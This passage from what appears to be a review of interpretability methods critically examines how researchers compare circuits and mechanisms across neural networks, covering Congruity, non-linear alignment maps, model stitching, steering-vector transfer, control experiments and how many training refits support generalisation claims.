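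Sun and Toneva trained 100 variants of the transformer for each algorithm, using interchange interventions during training to preserve the original algorithm. The variants had two to six layers and widths from 32 to 2,048, and all 600 were at least 96% accurate.

Networks built for the same algorithm had high congruity. Congruity averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. The 0.43 average seems to include all 16 comparisons in the sorting group, four of which compare an algorithm with itself. If those four scored close to 1, different sorting algorithms averaged only about 0.24. Either way, pairs of algorithms that share a sorting step scored higher than pairs that don't, so congruity may measure degrees of similarity.

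This is good evidence that Congruity can detect differences between algorithms, even when the networks vary a lot in size. But the training pushed all 100 variants of an algorithm to represent the same intermediate values, which probably made their activations easier to match. Networks that learned the same algorithm independently might resemble each other less.

The labels are also uncertain. A network built to sort the list and check for equal differences might also pass the tests for sorting it and checking for alternating odd and even numbers. If every implementation of either algorithm also passed the tests for the other, the two algorithms would be equivalent under Sun and Toneva's own principle. Labelling each network with the algorithm it was built for doesn't show whether they are equivalent.

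### GPT-2 and Pythia

Sun and Toneva then tested pretrained models on identifying indirect objects. For example, the model should complete "John and Mary went out, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They made ten variants of each model by replacing the outputs of attention heads outside its published circuit with those from a sentence with the names swapped. They compared activations on 200 sentences.

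The average congruity between GPT-2 and Pythia models was 0.13, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. The similarity within families matches earlier findings. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, reproduced GPT-2 small's circuit in GPT-2 medium with minor differences, and Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, found a similar algorithm across Pythia models. Two pairs from different families had higher congruity, Pythia-160M with GPT-2 medium and Pythia-410M with GPT-2 small, and Sun and Toneva cannot fully explain why.

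Congruity's agreement with earlier research is weaker support than it seems. Those studies describe one circuit for each model, and each model may have many others that would pass the same tests. Congruity has therefore reproduced a grouping of published explanations, which may not be the right way to group the models.

The published circuits do not divide neatly by model family either. Tigges and colleagues found that certain heads help Pythia models by making the repeated name less likely, whereas similar heads in GPT-2 small hurt performance by making the correct name less likely. But Merullo and colleagues found that the most important head in GPT-2 medium also makes the repeated name less likely, so in this respect it is more like Pythia than like GPT-2 small.

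Models in the same family also share much of their architecture and training data. Anything that makes their activations alike would raise the congruity within families, even if it is unrelated to the algorithm. A more convincing test would include two models from one family that perform a task differently, or two from different families that perform it the same way.

Tigges and colleagues found that the circuits larger Pythia models use to identify indirect objects include heads that detect duplicate words, but the circuit in Pythia-160M does not. Interpreting only Pythia-160M would miss that difference, even if the overall algorithm is the same. Sun and Toneva therefore go too far when they conclude, from the high congruity among Pythia models, that interpreting Pythia-160M is enough to understand how Pythia-2.8B does the task.

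### Punctuation and parts of speech

Sun and Toneva also used Congruity to compare two tasks within GPT-2. In one, the model sees a few words labelled by part of speech and has to label another word. The other is ordinary text prediction, which they grouped by the type of the next token. They argue that if predicting some tokens works like identifying parts of speech, researchers could begin to understand text prediction through the simpler task.

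Congruity with the part-of-speech task was 0.48 across all tokens. Scores for articles and prepositions did not differ significantly from this average. Scores were significantly higher for sentence-ending punctuation and for closing brackets and quotation marks, as Sun and Toneva had expected for tokens that depend mainly on grammar. The difference was small for opening brackets and for punctuation in general.

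It is unclear what a score of 0.48 means here. The score is higher than the average of 0.43 among the sorting algorithms, although labelling words and predicting arbitrary text seem to have much less in common than those algorithms do. Both tasks also use the same network, which could raise the score for every group of tokens. The differences between groups are more informative than the scores themselves, but no independent evidence shows which groups should match.

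The result for closing brackets is also hard to interpret. Sun and Toneva note that a one-layer transformer can predict a closing bracket using a simple pattern that looks back for an earlier token. Such a model would not need information about parts of speech. The high congruity could therefore come from something else that the two tasks share.

### How the choice of circuit affects the result

For a pretrained model, the researcher's choice of circuit determines which components she perturbs. Sun and Toneva acknowledge that the perturbations define which interpretations the algorithm compares. So the existence of many valid circuits is still a problem for Congruity, even though nobody has to write down an interpretation.

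The first XOR network had 85 perfect circuits. Suppose a researcher chooses one and perturbs parts of the network outside it while keeping the outputs correct. All her variants still contain the chosen circuit, but the perturbations may break many of the other 84. The variants then implement the interpretations that fit her circuit, but not necessarily those that fit the others. If she does the same for a second network, she is again comparing one chosen circuit from each network.

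Sun and Toneva point out that a researcher doesn't have to find a minimal circuit, only components that she can remove individually without affecting the behaviour. This makes the method much less work. But two redundant heads will both look unimportant when removed individually, and a variant that perturbs both may no longer implement the interpretation. She should therefore check that every variant still performs the task.

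To measure how much her choice of circuit matters, she could compare a network with itself, using a different valid circuit to produce each set of variants. If the choice makes no difference, the congruity will be about 1. If the network scores only 0.4 with itself, a score of 0.4 between two networks is no evidence that their interpretations differ.

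## When a flexible mapping makes different networks look alike

Many tests for a shared mechanism depend on a map learned from examples. The map may connect a network's activations to an algorithm's variables or to another network's activations. If the map is flexible enough, it can create the agreement the researcher is looking for, even when one of the networks is untrained.

### Any algorithm fits under an unrestricted map

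Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, study alignment maps that convert each layer's activations into the same number of new coordinates and can be reversed exactly. The researcher assigns some of these coordinates to a variable in the algorithm. For an interchange intervention, she converts the activations, replaces the variable's coordinates with their values on another input, and converts the result back into activations.

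They prove that if the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves the task, under all possible interchange interventions. The theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
- Different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer.
- Every layer has activations that lead to each possible output.
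- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a spare neuron in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The earlier XOR algorithm, P AND Q with P = A OR B and Q = NOT (A AND B), shows how this can happen. Suppose the four inputs produce four different hidden states. The map can use one coordinate for P and the rest to record the input. Setting P to 1 on the input (0, 0) gives a combination that no input produces. The algorithm returns 1 in this case, so the map only has to convert the combination into a hidden state that makes the network output 1. Setting P to 0 on any of the other three inputs also gives a combination that no input produces, and the map can send each of these to a hidden state that makes the network output 0. Every intervention on P then gives the same output as the algorithm, whether or not the network computes A OR B.

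If two networks meet the assumptions for every algorithm under consideration, each network's explanation set contains all of those algorithms. The two sets are therefore equal, and their Jaccard index is 1 before anyone runs an experiment. The sets can differ only if a network fails the assumptions for some algorithm, for instance because the algorithm has more consecutive steps than the network has layers.

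The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second holds with probability 1 for untrained transformers, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory, because a narrow final layer may make it impossible for some outputs to be the most likely, but they argue that this is rare in practice.

### Perfect scores on untrained language models

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can find it from a limited number of examples. Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to learn such maps. They compared three classes of map: the identity map, which uses the neurons as they are; orthogonal maps, which are linear; and non-linear maps built from reversible neural networks of various sizes.

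Their first task gives a small network four vectors. The network has to answer "true" if the first two and the last two both match, or if neither pair does. One algorithm for this computes the two equalities separately and then compares them. In a trained three-layer network, linear maps aligned well with this algorithm in the early layers but much worse in the third, while non-linear maps were nearly perfect in all three. The non-linear result may be wrong, because the network may have merged the two equalities into its answer by the third layer, and the non-linear map may have reconstructed them from what was left. Even on an untrained network, the most complex map reached over 80% accuracy, where guessing would give about 50%.

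Another algorithm for the same task stores a copy of the first vector, and no learned map aligned it with the trained network much better than chance. With 1,000 training examples, the non-linear map reached more than 99% accuracy on those examples, but with 1.28 million it stayed at or below 55%. The map probably lacked the capacity for the complicated function that the theorem requires. A larger map might have succeeded, so a failed search is weak evidence that two networks differ.

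The second task was identifying indirect objects, with Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names follow the pattern ABAB ("Juana and Kristi … Juana gave it to Kristi") or ABBA. Non-linear maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on untrained models of all sizes. These models cannot do the task, so the theorem does not cover them, and the ability they lacked must have come from the map.

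In the largest model, an eight-layer non-linear map was almost perfectly accurate throughout training, although the model only began to solve the task around step 3,000. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's own and came close to 100% only at the end of training.

In these experiments, the test sentences were new but reused names from the fitting sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names for fitting and testing, even complex maps failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, non-linear maps remained perfect and linear maps remained fairly accurate. The maps for the untrained model had probably learned what to do with particular names, which testing only on new sentences would not have revealed.

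### Restricting the map is also an assumption

The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps, as most studies of causal abstraction do. But this assumes that networks encode variables in linear subspaces of their activations, which nobody has established for all variables. Sutter and colleagues cite research that found non-linear encodings of syntax in language models and of sequences in recurrent networks. They call the problem the non-linear representation dilemma, because almost any explanation fits a network when the maps are unrestricted, but requiring linear maps makes the result depend on an assumption that the test cannot check.

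Assuming that networks encode variables linearly can create false differences between them. Suppose one network encodes "the names match" as a direction in its activations, while another encodes it as the length of the activation vector, whatever its direction. A linear map can isolate the variable in the first network but not in the second. A researcher who relied on linear maps would report that only the first network computes the variable, although both do.

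Restricting the mapping to be linear doesn't fully prevent false agreement either. An orthogonal matrix in 1,024 dimensions has 523,776 free parameters. Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that the maps had learned part of the task themselves.

They recommend deciding case by case. They lean towards linear maps here because linear accuracy closely matches the model's progress in training, but they admit that they cannot justify this preference formally. Their results seem to justify a weaker rule for comparisons, that of starting with the simplest class of map that could plausibly work and treating success with a much more complex one as little evidence.

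### Stitching two networks together

A researcher can also connect two networks directly, without naming an algorithm. In *model stitching*, she runs the first network up to a chosen layer, converts that layer's activations with a map, and feeds the result into the remaining layers of the second network. She trains only the map. If the combined network performs well, researchers usually conclude that the two networks represent similar information.

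This conclusion is often wrong. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, successfully stitched together classifiers with very different biases. They did the same with networks trained on other tasks and other kinds of data, stitching them into image classifiers trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) or ImageNet (photographs). Even clustered random noise worked in place of the first network's activations.

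Suppose that in a set of images every circle is red and every square is blue. One network classifies the images by colour and another by shape. If the map turns the first network's states for "red" and "blue" into states that the second classifies as "circle" and "square", the combined network will be right every time. Noise can work in the same way if each class has its own cluster, because the map can send each cluster to a state that produces the right label. These clusters contain no information about an image except its class.

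An image of a red square would expose the difference between the two networks. The second network alone would answer "square", but the combined network would answer "circle". Testing on new images doesn't help if colour and shape always go together in those images too.

An earlier study, *Model Stitching* (2023), found a related problem in small image classifiers. Stitching worked well when the layer in the first network came later than the layer in the second, even if the two were far apart. A late layer may already contain most of the answer, so the map can pass the answer on without reproducing the second network's usual state at that point.

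How similar two networks look depends heavily on how the researcher trains the map. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues that training on the final output is too loose, because the map can exploit irregularities in how the second network reaches its decisions. Matching the second network's activations directly can be too strict, because it penalises differences that don't affect the later layers. As a compromise, the paper proposes training the map so that the combined network reproduces the second network's activations in the later layers, up to the one before the output.

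### Transplanting part of a state

Stitching replaces the second network's whole state. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, extends interchange interventions to pairs of networks, so that only part of the state changes. The method learns a rotation for each network, Q₁ and Q₂ (each also multiplied by a constant), that gathers the activity relevant to the behaviour into the first few coordinates. If h₁ is a state of the first network and h₂ a state of the second, the new state of the second is

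h₂′ = Q₂⁻¹[(I − D)Q₂h₂ + DQ₁h₁],

where D keeps the first few coordinates and sets the rest to zero. For example, if Q₁h₁ is (5, 2, 8), Q₂h₂ is (3, 7, 1) and D keeps one coordinate, the method rotates (5, 7, 1) back into the second network and lets it continue.

Grant trained small recurrent networks to read between 1 and 20 objects and then produce the same number of responses. If the first network has read five objects and the second has read three, a successful transplant makes the second respond five times. Grant trained the rotations on transplants in both directions and within each network, which makes the rotations less likely to rely on irrelevant activity. Grant reports the accuracy in the worst direction.

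For pairs of these networks, stitching was almost perfect with a map of rank 2, which passes on only two dimensions of information, while transplants needed about four dimensions. According to Grant, stitching is easier because it needs only one adequate state for each behaviour and can draw on activity in the first network that the first network itself doesn't use. A transplant has to work alongside whatever remains of the second network's state.

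The method also distinguished networks that looked similar under other measures. CKA and RSA gave fairly high scores to a recurrent network and a transformer trained on the same counting task, but the transplants mostly failed. Earlier research had found that such transformers recount the objects at every step, so changing one hidden state would not change the count they use later.

In another test, Grant compared recurrent networks trained on different counting tasks, such as responding with the count modulo 4 or the count rounded to the nearest multiple of 3. An algorithm with a single number variable fitted each network well, but the number transferred less well between networks trained on different tasks. A researcher who tested the algorithm only in each network separately would have concluded that the networks shared it and missed that they encode the number differently.

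These are toy tasks with two training seeds per variant, and Grant notes that the method cannot guarantee that a transplant excludes all irrelevant activity. Requiring success in both directions is still a useful precaution. If one network tracks both colour and shape and another tracks only colour, a map from the first to the second may work perfectly while the reverse map fails.

### Moving steering vectors between language models

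For large language models, researchers have mostly transferred single directions. A *steering vector* is a direction that changes a model's behaviour when added to its activations, for example by making the model answer in French.

*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) took vectors from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B that change the response language and used a learned linear map to transfer them to layer 33 of Gemma-2-9B. They changed the response language there too. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) also transferred vectors from small to large models. Its steering was more effective when it expressed a vector in terms of sparse-autoencoder features and mapped those features than when it mapped the vector itself.

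Neither result would mean much if the map had learned the behaviour from the data used to fit it. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fitted its map by least squares to the models' unembedding vectors, which convert final activations into a score for each token. The fit used no steering data. In most cases, steering vectors mapped from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters still affected the 8-billion-parameter model much as they had the original models.

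*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) fits a rotation between two models on some concepts and tests it on others that share no word stem with them. It compares the transferred vector with the second model's own vector for the concept, a random direction, and a vector transferred with a shuffled rotation. The random direction shows how much any push of that size would change the output. The shuffled rotation is fitted after pairing each concept in one model with the wrong concept in the other, so it shows how much of the effect comes from lying among the second model's concept vectors, whichever concept they represent.

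A successful transfer also depends on what the direction is used for. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) distinguishes steering from probing, which uses a direction to read a concept from the activations. Suppose the second model's activations are twice as large as the first's. A steering vector has to double to have the same effect, but a probe's weights have to halve to give the same score. In general, the researcher transfers a steering vector with the map from the first model to the second, and a probe with the transpose of the map from the second model to the first. The two rules give the same result if the map is a rotation.

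The same paper points out that transfer tests what a direction does in the second model, not whether the two models' representations are identical. Transfer is even further from showing that the models share a circuit, because they could respond to the same push towards French but use different components to recognise that a prompt is in French.

### Controls for a learned map

Five controls address different ways in which a map can create agreement.

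| Control | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict the map to a simple class | A map that computes the variable itself | Variables encoded in a form that the class can't reach |
| Fit and test on different inputs | Memorised facts about particular inputs | Shortcuts that work on all the inputs |
| Repeat the test with an untrained network | Agreement due to the input, the architecture or the map | Agreement that any two trained networks would show |
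| Repeat it with networks known to differ | Agreement that any two trained networks would show | Differences subtler than the known one |
| Report scores for maps of increasing complexity | A verdict that holds for only one choice of map | Shared weaknesses of all the maps |

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the general case for using untrained networks as controls. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because it did not correct for the number of comparisons. The paper argues that interpretability methods produce similar false discoveries, and that researchers should repeat the whole analysis on randomised versions of the network.

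In one example, linear probes read the sentiment of film reviews from every layer of BERT far better than guessing would. But no layer did significantly better than the same layer in 100 copies of BERT with random weights. For parts of speech, only the middle layers significantly outperformed the random copies. The other layers can still contain the information, because much of it is already present in the words and survives processing by random weights. Comparing BERT with the random copies therefore measures what training has added.

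The researcher also has to choose what to randomise. For probes that predict the location of places from their names, the paper kept Pythia-160M's trained embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in latitude and longitude, and passing them through random layers reduced this to 38%. The trained model did significantly better than that in its final layers. Randomising the embeddings too would have made those layers appear to add information that the embeddings already contained.

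Such controls can be cheap. Twenty randomised networks are enough for a p-value just below 0.05, and some kinds of randomisation need no retraining.

*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests replacing the first network in a stitching experiment with an untrained one to measure how much the map itself has learned. If stitching reaches 95% accuracy with a trained first network and 90% with an untrained one, the first network's training accounts for little of the accuracy.

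The colour network and the shape network would both easily beat this control, because each has learned to separate the classes. The researcher therefore also needs pairs of networks that she knows to be different, such as networks trained to use different cues or the sorting and counting transformers described earlier. Grant tried something similar with versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model fine-tuned to be toxic or non-toxic. Toxic models aligned better with each other than with non-toxic ones, but non-toxic models did not align significantly better with each other than with toxic ones, so the test only partly detected the known difference.

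The last control combines the others. Here are made-up accuracies for transplants between two networks of interest, with the same test on two control pairs:

| Map | Networks of interest | One network untrained | Networks known to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering of neurons | 58% | 50% | 51% |
| Rotation | 91% | 54% | 60% |
| Small non-linear map | 97% | 79% | 88% |
| Large non-linear map | 100% | 100% | 100% |

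With rotations, the networks of interest score 31 points higher than the networks known to differ. With the large non-linear map, every pair scores 100%, so that score is no evidence of a shared mechanism. The small non-linear map still gives a 9-point gap, which is useful to readers who doubt that the networks encode the variable linearly. If the researcher reports only the map with the largest gap, any permutation test has to repeat that selection for each permutation.

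## From the networks tested to a claim about scales and training runs

A comparison can pass every control and still support conclusions only about the networks tested. Researchers usually want to claim more, studying a small model to learn about larger ones, or a single training run because they expect others to turn out the same way. Two studies of language models, from 2023 and 2024, made influential claims of this kind before anyone had counted how many valid explanations a network can have.

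### Pythia circuits across training and scale

Tigges and colleagues asked whether a circuit found at the end of training also describes the model earlier in training, and whether it carries over to models of other sizes. They used the Pythia models because the developers had saved 154 checkpoints of each one during training on 300 billion tokens. In models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, they used EAP-IG to extract circuits for four tasks: identifying indirect objects, Greater-Than, subject–verb agreement, and choosing a pronoun to match a name. For each combination of model, checkpoint and task, they kept only the smallest circuit they found that recovered at least 80% of the model's performance.

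The heads in these circuits changed during training. In Pythia-160M, one head began copying the correct name into the answer after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion. Near the end of training, a head in a later layer took over from the main head for continuing sequences such as "Thursday, Friday". The model's performance stayed about the same.

Tigges and colleagues therefore used the indirect-object task to test whether the algorithm had stayed the same. At the end of training, Pythia-160M seemed to work in three steps. Induction heads detect the repeated name, inhibition heads pass on a signal to avoid it, and name-mover heads copy the other name. The researchers measured each step with *path patching*, which replaces one head's output with its value on an altered prompt and lets the change reach the model's output only through chosen components. A step's score is the effect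 of the heads with the expected role, divided by the effect of all the heads that could influence that step. For example, if all earlier heads have a combined effect of 2.0 through the name-mover heads, and inhibition heads account for 1.2 of it, the score is 60%.

In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the scores stayed fairly level once the circuit had formed. They were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that act directly on the output. Tigges and colleagues concluded that the algorithm is stable during training and similar across model sizes.

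These results support the claim that the models' valid explanations overlap at a fairly coarse level of description, since one account, stated in terms of types of head, explains much of the measured effect in every model tested. The researchers did not test a rival account, so the results do not show that the models share all their valid explanations. A score of 60% also leaves 40% of the effect to heads with no known role, and two models could differ completely in that 40%. The test for the first step was lenient, because a head qualified if its score for induction or duplicate detection was above average, although the researchers also inspected attention patterns by hand.

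The many checkpoints add less evidence than the same number of independent training runs would, because they come from one run per size. They can show that an algorithm persisted in that run, but not that a new run would learn it. Tigges and colleagues point out that they studied only one model family and simple tasks, and that harder tasks might allow a greater variety of algorithms.

### From GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium

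Merullo and colleagues started from a published circuit for identifying indirect objects in GPT-2 small. They applied the same path-patching procedure to GPT-2 medium with 1,000 prompts, working backwards from the output, and found every type of head in the published circuit. They extracted one circuit for this task, so the comparison again uses one explanation from each model.

This supports the claim that the circuits overlap in their types of heads. Following the published procedure made the comparison fair, but it also made the researchers more likely to find a similar circuit, because they looked for each type of head where the earlier analysis had found it. They did not search for alternative circuits in either model.

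The study's best-known number, an overlap of 78%, compares two tasks within GPT-2 medium, not the two models. The tasks are the indirect-object task and naming the colour of one of three objects described in the prompt. Together, their circuits contained 32 heads and shared 25 of them, which gives a Jaccard index of 0.78. The Greater-Than circuit in the same model shared only 3 of its 18 components with the indirect-object circuit.

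An intervention on the colour task gives better evidence that findings can transfer between model sizes. GPT-2 medium chose the right colour only 49.6% of the time. In the indirect-object circuit, inhibition heads steer the mover heads away from the wrong name, but on the colour task they spread their attention over all the colours. Merullo and colleagues made three inhibition heads, and one head that directly lowers the score of whatever it attends to, attend to the wrong colours, which raised accuracy to 93.7%.

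Some of this improvement is unsurprising, because the researchers had to know which colours were wrong, and ruling those out leaves the right one. The mover heads' response is more informative. Their attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average, as expected from the circuit in GPT-2 small. A correct prediction about how a larger model will respond is stronger evidence than a second circuit that resembles the first. But the study covers one training run each for two models from the same family.

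### Later checks on the same models and tasks

Neither study established how many other circuits would have passed its tests. Many probably would have, because later searches (described in earlier sections) found different circuits for the same task, both for identifying indirect objects in GPT-2 small and for copying in the Pythia models.

These results are evidence against treating either published circuit as the only one. They are weaker evidence against a shared algorithm, because the connections that differed between the Pythia circuits mostly worked on each other's prompts. The Pythia and GPT-2 models also fall into separate groups by congruity score, although that method has its own problems. None of these checks involved retraining the models, so they don't show whether the models would learn the same thing in another training run.

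### Five ways in which mechanisms can correspond

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what justifies extending a finding from one model to another. Trott defines a model instance by its architecture, initial parameters and training data. In a companion essay, *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* (Trott, 2025), Trott imagines a researcher who reports that heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 of Pythia-14M link adjectives to nouns. Retraining the model would change which head numbers do this, so the researcher has to base any claim about other models on something other than head numbers.

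Neuroscientists face a similar problem, since no two brains are identical. They match cells by function, location, connections and other properties. Trott proposes five analogous axes for language models.

| Axis | What corresponds | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The job that the components do | Removing these heads has the same effect on behaviour in both models |
| Positional | The layer, or the relative depth | These heads are about halfway through both models |
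| Developmental | When the components emerge | These heads appear after about 2 billion tokens |
| Relational | How they interact with other components | These heads come just after previous-token heads |
| Configurational | A region of weight space or activation space | The heads' weights have a similar geometry |

According to Trott, induction heads meet the first four standards reasonably well. The fifth concerns regions of weight space, and a claim about those regions has to treat reordered or rotated copies of a network as equivalent.

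Trott also replies to several objections. One is that generalisation would not matter if interpretability aimed only to describe individual models. Trott answers that the field does seek general claims, including claims of universality. Another is that automated tools could analyse every new model separately. Trott replies that researchers would still need a way to describe which models are alike and why.

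A critic could also say that function alone settles whether two circuits are the same. Trott agrees that function is the only strictly necessary axis, but argues that agreement on the other axes strengthens the case. Whether it does depends on why the circuits agree. Tigges and colleagues found that name-mover heads emerged after 2 to 8 billion tokens at every model size they examined. All Pythia models train on the same dataset, which could lead them to learn a task at about the same time even if they solve it differently. Similar timing is therefore fairly weak evidence of a shared circuit.

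The other objections concern the available evidence. Trott's experiment, described next, covers a very simple type of head in closely related models, and most developers do not release repeated training runs. Trott replies that researchers should first establish whether generalisation works in an easy case, and that a question can be important even if hard to study. Trott adds that existing models reflect particular research and commercial interests, so they are not a representative sample of possible models.

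### What nine training runs have in common

In 2025, van der Wal and colleagues released PolyPythias, a suite of repeated training runs that includes nine random seeds for each of several small Pythia models. Trott used the seeds at four sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, to study heads that attend to the previous token. For each run, Trott measured how strongly each head attended to the previous token in ten English stories, and tracked the highest score at 16 checkpoints.

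The scores tended to rise sharply at around 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. The curves for pairs of runs had an average correlation of 0.99 when the models were the same size and 0.95 when the sizes differed. The heads' positions varied more. In the smallest model, for example, the strongest head was in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others.

The similar onset is better evidence than the correlations, since any two curves that start low, rise once and level off will be highly correlated. Trott also found that larger models reached higher peaks, but the 410-million-parameter model has 384 heads and the 14-million-parameter model has 24, so the larger model's highest score would tend to be higher by chance. Trott did not remove any heads, so the results show where heads attend but not what the models use them for.

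Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied how models handle words with several meanings, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". For pairs of sentences containing the same word, they compared a model's representations of the word with people's ratings of how closely its meanings were related. In the main release of Pythia-14M, two heads in layer 3 attended strongly to the word before "lamb". Zeroing the weights that direct these heads' attention worsened the match with human ratings more than doing the same to two other heads in the layer.

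They then tracked attention in the nine other seeds. In all nine, the largest changes came between steps 1,000 and 2,000. But the head that attended most strongly to the disambiguating word was in layer 3 in about half the runs and in layer 4 in the rest. If the true split is even, a researcher with three runs has a 1 in 4 chance of finding the head in the same layer every time, and could wrongly conclude that its position is fixed.

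This attention develops at a similar point in training in all nine seeds. But Rivière and Trott removed heads only from the main releases of the 14- and 410-million-parameter models, so whether the heads have the same effect in each seed remains untested.

The choice of prompts also affected whether the two model sizes looked alike. When Rivière and Trott changed the phrase to "friendly sort of lamb", one of the two heads in Pythia-14M attended mainly to "of", so it may just attend to the previous token. Several heads in Pythia-410M still attended to "friendly", and some also attended to the relevant word when it was a verb or a noun. A researcher who used only the original prompts could have concluded that both models have the same kind of head for distinguishing meanings.

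In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) compared four training runs of a two-layer model with 3 million parameters. They described each predicted token with 16 numbers, one per attention head. Each number measures how changes to the head's weights affect the prediction of that token relative to the model's overall performance. They then drew a two-dimensional map for each run, placing tokens with similar numbers close together.

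The maps looked alike, with the same kinds of token, such as spaces or the ends of words, in the same parts. Wang and colleagues describe this as a form of universality. Their approach avoids the need to match heads, because renumbering the heads leaves the distances between tokens unchanged. But models trained on the same text could organise tokens similarly and still use different circuits. Earlier work gives more direct evidence about circuits, since the same measure distinguished the heads in the induction circuit in all four runs.

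### How much a few refits can establish

We can treat refits as a random sample of all the runs that the same training recipe could produce. If a share p of those runs lacks a mechanism, the chance that n independent refits all have it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit for p at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Number of refits, all with the mechanism | Share of runs that could still lack it |
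|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 9 | 28% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 299 | 1% |

A researcher who finds a mechanism in five refits out of five can't rule out that 45% of runs lack it. Bali and colleagues trained 50 refits for each of their smaller architectures, and even finding the mechanism in all 50 would leave a limit of about 6%. These are upper limits, so the true share of runs without the mechanism could still be zero. A single exception among nine refits raises the limit from 28% to 43%.

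The calculation assumes that the test never finds a mechanism that isn't there. If the test wrongly passes 20% of the networks that lack the mechanism, and all five networks tested pass, the upper limit on the share of networks that lack it rises from 45% to 56%.

It also assumes that the researcher chose the explanation before looking at these refits. Suppose she has 100 candidate explanations, each valid in a random half of all runs. About three will pass in all five refits by luck. She can avoid this by choosing a candidate using some refits and then testing it in new ones.

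Extra circuits, prompts or checkpoints do not increase n, because they come from the same training runs. The 75 Pythia circuits discussed earlier came from five models of different sizes, so n is 1 at each size. How a researcher should divide her computing budget depends on her claim. For an overlap claim, she can test one candidate explanation in many refits. An equality claim requires lists of explanations, which may leave enough computing power for only a few refits.

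### Why related models are not independent draws

The limits in the table apply only to runs like those in the sample. Refits share their architecture, data and training recipe, so 50 successful refits provide good evidence about a 51st but little about a model trained on different text. For example, a mechanism might appear every time because the text contains many repeated phrases, and disappear if the developers removed the repetition. Changes to the recipe can matter too. Bali and colleagues found that attention heads in several architectures matched better across refits after a change of optimiser.

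If a researcher trains one model at each of five sizes and finds a difference, she can't tell whether size or the random seed caused it. A similar head appeared in two different layers across the nine Pythia-14M runs, even though the models were all the same size. She needs several refits at each size to separate the two causes.

Extending a pattern beyond the largest size tested requires the further assumption that it continues in larger models. It may not, even within a family. Tigges and colleagues measured performance in Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, but extracted circuits only from those with up to 2.8 billion. Models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned to identify indirect objects fastest, while those with 6.9 and 12 billion learned at about the pace of Pythia-160M.

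Counting several models from one family as separate pieces of evidence can greatly exaggerate the sample size. Statisticians use a correction for samples that come in groups. If n models come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between models in the same group, the effective sample size is roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

For twelve models from two families of six, the effective sample size would be 12 if models in a family were no more alike than models from different families (ρ = 0), and 2 if every model in a family always had the same mechanism (ρ = 1). With ρ at 0.8, it is 2.4. If all twelve tested models have the mechanism, up to about 71% of models in general could still lack it, compared with 22% if the twelve were independent. The value of 0.8 is only an illustration, since the true correlation for mechanisms is unknown.

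Separate families are not fully independent either, because developers often train on similar web text and borrow each other's architectures. And no one can draw a random sample from all possible language models. To make a broader claim, a researcher can choose families that differ as much as possible in data and design, then state which differences the sample covers.

### A reporting statement for an invented comparison

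The statement below describes an invented experiment with made-up numbers. A researcher has trained ten refits of a 6-layer model and ten of a 12-layer model on the same text. She asks whether the two sizes share a circuit for subject–verb agreement. Her candidate circuit, G, has three steps: one head finds the subject, a later head carries its number (singular or plural) to the position before the verb, and the MLPs after that favour the matching verb.

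| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Choose "is" or "are" when another noun stands between the subject and the verb, with 250 prompts for searching and 250 for testing |
| Criteria | With everything outside the circuit resampled from prompts in which both nouns have the opposite number, the circuit gives the full network's answer on at least 90% of test prompts |
| Explanations per network | 30 searches per refit, which found 11 to 24 distinct circuits; the estimated chance that another search would find a new one is 13% to 60%, so the lists are incomplete |
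| Matching rule | Heads match if they have the same role on a separate set of prompts, whatever their layer; circuits are compared as sets of connections between roles |
| Claim form | Overlap: G passes in all 20 refits; the researcher chose G using four other refits |
| Overlap score | Mean Jaccard index of 0.42 between sizes, compared with 0.62 for repeated searches of one refit and 0.22 for circuits of equal size for different tasks; the rescaled score is 0.50 |
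| Controls | None of 200 random circuits of the same size passed; G failed in all five networks trained on text in which verbs agree with the nearest noun; with mean ablation, G passed in 18 of the 20 refits |
| Population | New refits of these two architectures with the same data and training recipe; at each size, up to 26% of runs could lack G at 95% confidence |

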